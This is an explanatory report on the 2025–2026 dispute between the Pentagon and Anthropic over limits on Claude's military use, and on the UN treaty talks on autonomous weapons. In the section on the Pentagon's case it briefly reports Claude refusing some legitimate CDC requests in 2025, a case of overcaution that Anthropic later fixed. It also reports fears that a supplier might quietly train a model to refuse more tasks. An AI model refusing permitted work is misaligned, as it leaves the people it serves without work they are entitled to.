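American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use Claude for purposes such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but always excluded the two disputed uses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. The exclusions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the exclusions.

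In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on the military's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary (the Trump administration calls him the secretary of war), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, for three months. During that time, an Anthropic executive questioned a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had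 no objection to Claude's use there, but some officials began to doubt whether they could rely on the company.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, even though the second implied that the military needed it.

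Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the people they appoint should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, a software company should have no more say over how the military uses its product than a shell manufacturer has over where the army fires its shells. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were mainly arguing about who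 has the final say over how the military uses Claude.

The Pentagon also argues that a restricted model might fail during an operation. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour while troops were fighting. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. A commander under missile attack would have little time to wait for an answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

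The technical part of this argument weakened in court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after supplying it, and that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate a model already in use. The government still feared that Anthropic might secretly train the next version to refuse more tasks. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but testers can only try the requests they think of. Claude had already refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

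Michael has described the restrictions much more broadly than Anthropic does. On 20 November 2026 he told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). RedState, a conservative outlet that welcomed the Pentagon's later court win, says Anthropic does allow weapons development.

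### Anthropic's case

Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions. It did not claim that autonomous weapons are always wrong. Amodei told Michael that the company's view came from knowing how the models fail, rather than from second-guessing the Pentagon about war. A supplier can reasonably say this about its own product, but the argument would weaken as the models improved.

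Amodei wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". A language model could link millions of records, including the phone location data that some agencies already buy without a warrant. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow this as long as the government's lawyers approved.

The Pentagon's assurance that it had no such plans supports both sides' arguments. It suggests that Anthropic had little to fear, but also that the exclusions would barely have restricted the military. An assurance is also easier to abandon than a contract, and the next defence secretary might decide differently.

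Amodei denied wanting a say in operations. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### Two laws and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the two laws' definitions of supply chain risk differ.

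| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Left it in force, 8 April |
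| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, during which it gave the company a Top Secret clearance. It did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for the designation. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed it, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "we are very close here". Lin also found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" as the law defines the term, and that the government had not given it a fair chance to respond.

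The judge ruled that the government could not punish a supplier for its opinions. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and the government remained free to choose any supplier. MeriTalk reports that her ruling also overturned decisions by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates how the product works, and that the law does not require a bad motive. He concluded that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

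The two courts could reach different results on the designations because the laws define the risk differently, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it was mainly because of Anthropic's criticism, while the majority in Washington thought it was because the company had refused an essential contract term. The timing gives each view some support, because for years the government had penalized neither Amodei's campaigning for AI safety nor Anthropic's two exclusions. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier. It is a weaker explanation for Hegseth's announcement that contractors could do no business at all with Anthropic. That announcement went well beyond the designation that the Washington court upheld, which covers only work for the Pentagon.

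On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026).

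The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the government. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

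### One willing supplier is enough

A commander who wants to clear a square needs many soldiers and has a problem if half of them refuse, but a government that wants a language model needs only one supplier. Suppose four companies could provide a suitable model, and each decides independently, with a 50% chance of refusing. The government would have about a 94% chance of finding a supplier (1 − 0.5⁴). If each company were 80% likely to refuse, the chance would still be about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴).

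The Pentagon had little trouble finding another supplier, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. By June, Michael said the move to other suppliers was about two-thirds complete, and that the military was installing OpenAI's and Google's models on classified networks with minimal disruption. He had an obvious reason to play down any difficulty. CNBC, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, reported that the military still used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, so replacing it evidently took time. Anthropic's refusal seems to have made the Pentagon spend some months switching suppliers, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

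Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the rivals kept similar exclusions, because the full contracts are private. Hegseth's January order suggests that they had to accept "any lawful use". In a message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's terms came out only because the company sued.

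One company's decision may also influence another's. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, and a government would have more difficulty getting work done if engineers at every company refused to do it. But suppliers also notice what happens to a company that refuses. Anthropic told Lin that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment.

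Anthropic was financially strong enough to take the risk. When it went public on 19 November 2026, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion. A small firm that depended on military contracts would probably have given in.

If the Washington ruling stands, it could also discourage companies from building refusals into the models themselves. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs. On Katsas's reading, training a model to do this would seem to count as manipulation too, however good the reason. A defence secretary would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security, but the judges deferred heavily to the secretary on that question.

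### A veto held by a company

A company that can refuse the military also has power, and voters cannot remove its executives. Anthropic used its power to oppose mass surveillance, but another company could refuse to support a lawful defence of an ally because it had customers in the attacking country. Anthropic's restrictions also last only as long as its leaders are committed to them. It gave up most of them during the negotiations, and its new shareholders may care more about military contracts than its founders do.

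Hegseth's complaint about a veto is less persuasive when the Pentagon can switch suppliers. Anthropic could not make the military do anything, and it had offered to help with the switch. The complaint would be much stronger if one company had a model that nobody else could match. That company's refusal could stop a government from building a surveillance system, but it could also stop the government from defending the country. A company's refusal is therefore most effective as a check on the state when the company has a worrying amount of power.

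The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, supported Anthropic in court but does not want companies to set these limits. In an article that Homeland Security News Wire republished as *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, EFF's Matthew Guariglia argues that closed-door negotiations between a few powerful people should not decide how much surveillance Americans face. He wants Congress to pass privacy protections. A law would apply to every supplier and defence secretary, and the public could read it.

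This addresses the strongest points on both sides. Congress is elected, which answers the Pentagon's objection to unelected executives, and it could update the surveillance laws that Amodei considers out of date. But getting Congress to act is difficult. The Senate never voted on the 2024 bill about location data, and the limits on autonomous weapons come largely from the Pentagon's own policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite.

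The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents. Congress could use the reports to see how often the models fail and to help test Anthropic's claim that they are too unreliable for lethal decisions. But the bill would not by itself prevent the military from using a reliable model to watch Americans.

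## Treaty talks on autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

Since 2013, governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each party can choose which ones to join. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

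### From the first meetings to the guiding principles

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal group of government experts.

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter through the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They argued mainly that such weapons would be cheap, since they would not need the rare materials that nuclear weapons do, and that dictators and warlords would soon have them once a major power built them. The researchers thought the weapons would suit assassinations, killing members of an ethnic group and "subduing populations".

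In 2018 only 26 of the 88 participants in the talks supported a complete ban on autonomous weapons, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). France and Germany had proposed a political declaration on the human role, which Russia was ready to accept, but that failed as well.

In 2019 the parties agreed on 11 guiding principles. Among other things, these affirm that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. They also affirm that people remain responsible for using these weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not binding and do not specify what a person must know or do before an attack.

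By the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, 40 countries wanted new international law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking it. The United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but the proposal got little support. The conference gave the expert group ten more days of meetings and a vague mandate.

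### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The United States already had its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not mean that a person must approve each target. American officials have told other governments that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander who sends a drone to destroy tanks in a particular valley may have exercised enough judgement if he understands how the drone works and what else is in the valley.

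The directive is more specific about testing and approval. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

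The directive is not a statute, so a use could breach it and still be lawful. An "any lawful use" contract would therefore not by itself require the Pentagon to follow the directive.

### The Red Cross proposal

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for two sets of binding rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting their types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon can be unpredictable because of its design or the way someone uses it.

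Limits on area and duration matter because a weapon that searches for longer passes more things that could be misidentified as targets. Suppose a drone attacks the first lorry its software classifies as military, and the software misclassifies 2% of civilian lorries. If the drone searches one road for ten minutes and passes 10 civilian lorries, the chance of at least one misclassification is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If it roams for five hours and passes 300, the chance is over 99%, unless it finds a real target first.

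Under the proposal, Israel's Harpy could probably remain in use with restrictions, because it attacks radars. A quadcopter that selected human targets by itself would be illegal. Lavender would fall outside the rules, because analysts approve its targets, even if they do so quickly. A treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore leave one of the most worrying uses of AI in war unregulated.

Oddly, the ban on targeting people still allows a drone to destroy a tank, which usually kills the crew. But a tank is much easier than a person to identify as a military target. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and a camera may not tell them apart from soldiers who are still fighting. The Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds, and one of its experts told reporters that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

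The Red Cross points out that governments banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, and it wants governments to act equally early on autonomous weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The laser ban is an encouraging precedent but not a very close one, because armies could easily do without blinding lasers, whereas Russia and Ukraine want autonomy to get around jamming.

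### Whether existing law is enough

Armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It agreed that humans should control autonomous weapons, but wanted each state to decide how.

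This argument is fairly strong against the half of the proposed ban that covers unpredictable weapons. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, so the most unpredictable autonomous weapons are illegal without a new treaty. The argument is weaker against the ban on targeting people, because the law lets armies kill enemy soldiers and has no rule that a human must choose which ones.

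Existing law also leaves much to interpretation. One army might conclude that taking feasible precautions means limiting a drone's search to ten minutes, while another might allow five hours. Austria told the meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The United States agreed that governments should clarify how existing rules apply, but has preferred to do this without a binding text.

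The other objection is that new rules might block useful technology. Russia said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does, and India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding research and peaceful uses. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a good example of useful autonomy, since a sailor has no time to approve each shot. But the Red Cross would restrict such a gun rather than ban it, because it does not target people.

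A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave civilians less safe if software eventually became better than frightened soldiers at recognising them. The Red Cross replies that the most technologically advanced wars of recent years have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. This is a reason to distrust manufacturers' promises, but it doesn't show whether those wars would have killed fewer civilians without the technology.

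### The General Assembly and the September text

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on governments to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. Two months later, the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favour. Support rose to 166 votes in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records 164 votes in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions.

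The Assembly's requests grew stronger while support held up. In its 2025 resolution, it asked the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for negotiations without intending to sign the result.

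In Geneva, the expert group spent 30 days over three years writing the "elements" of a possible agreement. The text it adopted by consensus in early September 2026 describes what makes a weapon autonomous and requires enough human control and judgement to comply with humanitarian law.

An earlier, stricter draft called for limits on where, when and how often a weapon could attack, a way to switch it off, and an assurance that only a human could change its targets, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). France later said the final text left out subjects including limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

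Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening the text. The group removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability and traceability, and narrowed the text's scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. Even so, 76 states said they were ready to negotiate, 70 of them CCW parties.

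### Geneva, 16–21 November 2026

Before the Seventh Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support such rules. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95.

Russia, the United States and Israel resisted negotiating an agreement, mainly because it would be binding, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026). But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise (Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*).

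Some delegations at the conference would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 it should recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it becomes a binding protocol. Procedural disputes also stopped the conference from reviewing how well governments follow the CCW's existing rules, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

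Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The group's task has advanced a little, from listing elements to developing an instrument. But the group still works by consensus, so the countries that weakened the text in September can do so again, and can also stop the instrument from being made binding in 2028.

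### Routes to a treaty

Supporters could keep trying for a CCW protocol by consensus or use one of several routes that no single country can block at the start.

| Route | Speed | Membership | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol by consensus | No recommendation on legal form until 2028 | Could include the main military powers, though each may decline to join | Probably weak, since they would all have to agree to it |
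| CCW conference called by a majority | Could start once 65 parties agree | Open to all states | Depends on the text, and opponents can stay out |
| General Assembly process | Could start after a majority vote | Open to all UN members | Depends on the text, and opponents can stay out |
| Treaty among willing states | Probably the fastest | Mostly states that already agree | Could be strict, but only for members |

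The majority route comes from Article 8 of the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that a state can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN must call a conference if most parties agree. Since 70 parties have said they are ready to negotiate, supporters may already have the majority they need. Some of the 70 might hesitate to proceed without the military powers, and opponents would probably insist that the conference itself decide by consensus.

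Governments have concluded arms treaties without consensus before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, but the General Assembly adopted it by vote within a week. In October 1996 Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and they signed one in December 1997.

Diplomats quoted in News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) doubted that a ban would be much use if dozens of countries without such weapons joined and the producers did not. Campaigners hope that a ban would make the weapons disreputable even in countries that did not join, as they believe the landmine treaty did for landmines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and five European states that border Russia have left it since Russia invaded Ukraine.

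A treaty among willing states could still matter in wars like Sudan's if it banned exports and the suppliers joined.

South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them outside the CCW because separate forums could deepen divisions. The worry is fair, but after thirteen years of talks, threatening to move them may be one of the few ways to pressure countries that benefit from delay.

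### Checking what software does

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs an operator's permission to attack. A software update could remove that requirement without changing the aircraft.

Hardware gives some clues about whether a drone attacks autonomously, such as the missing antennas on the Molniya drones sent towards Zaporizhzhia. But someone may have chosen the exact target of a drone without an antenna beforehand, and a drone with an antenna may still attack without an operator's approval.

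Governments could require each weapon system to record what its sensors detected, who approved each attack and when, and to seal the record with a cryptographic code that would expose later changes. Inspectors could then check a random sample of attacks instead of every one. If 5% of 1,000 attacks lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one unapproved attack (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

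The method depends on governments handing over complete records, which few would do during a war. The records would also show only that somebody had pressed a button, so the analysts who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender could have left a perfect set of approvals. The September text no longer mentions traceability, which such records would provide.

The nearest existing check is a legal review of each new weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) notes that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires many states to conduct these reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined that protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. Each government examines its own weapons and rarely publishes the results. An update to a weapon could also make its earlier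 review worthless. France and the United States both said in September that the expert group still had to settle when governments should review modified systems.

### Police and rulers at home

A CCW protocol would probably not stop a president from sending autonomous drones against demonstrators. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars for the states that accepted it, but expressly excluded riots and isolated violence. New rules on the same terms could apply to a war like Sudan's but not to a crackdown in a country at peace. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap because it governs the Pentagon, not the police or immigration agents.

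Human rights law does apply at home, and broadly allows police to kill only when necessary to protect life. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons too. A treaty from the Assembly could build on this, whereas the September text in Geneva covers only humanitarian law. But firing on a peaceful crowd is already illegal, and a ruler willing to do it would probably ignore another rule about which weapon to use.

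Banning autonomous weapons outright would protect people better than banning only their use in war. Members of the landmine treaty may not make, keep or use anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, so a new ruler of a country that has complied inherits no mines to use. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people could work the same way if it covered development and possession. In 2021, China supported a ban only on use, which would leave governments free to build and keep the weapons.

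Governments might also insist on an exception for the police. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it against rioters. A government that had given up weapons that target people could also keep drones that recognise vehicles, then load software that recognises people.

A parliament can forbid its own police and soldiers to use autonomous weapons on the public without waiting for the Geneva talks to produce a treaty. It could also make commanders criminally liable for ordering their use, which would give them a reason to refuse.
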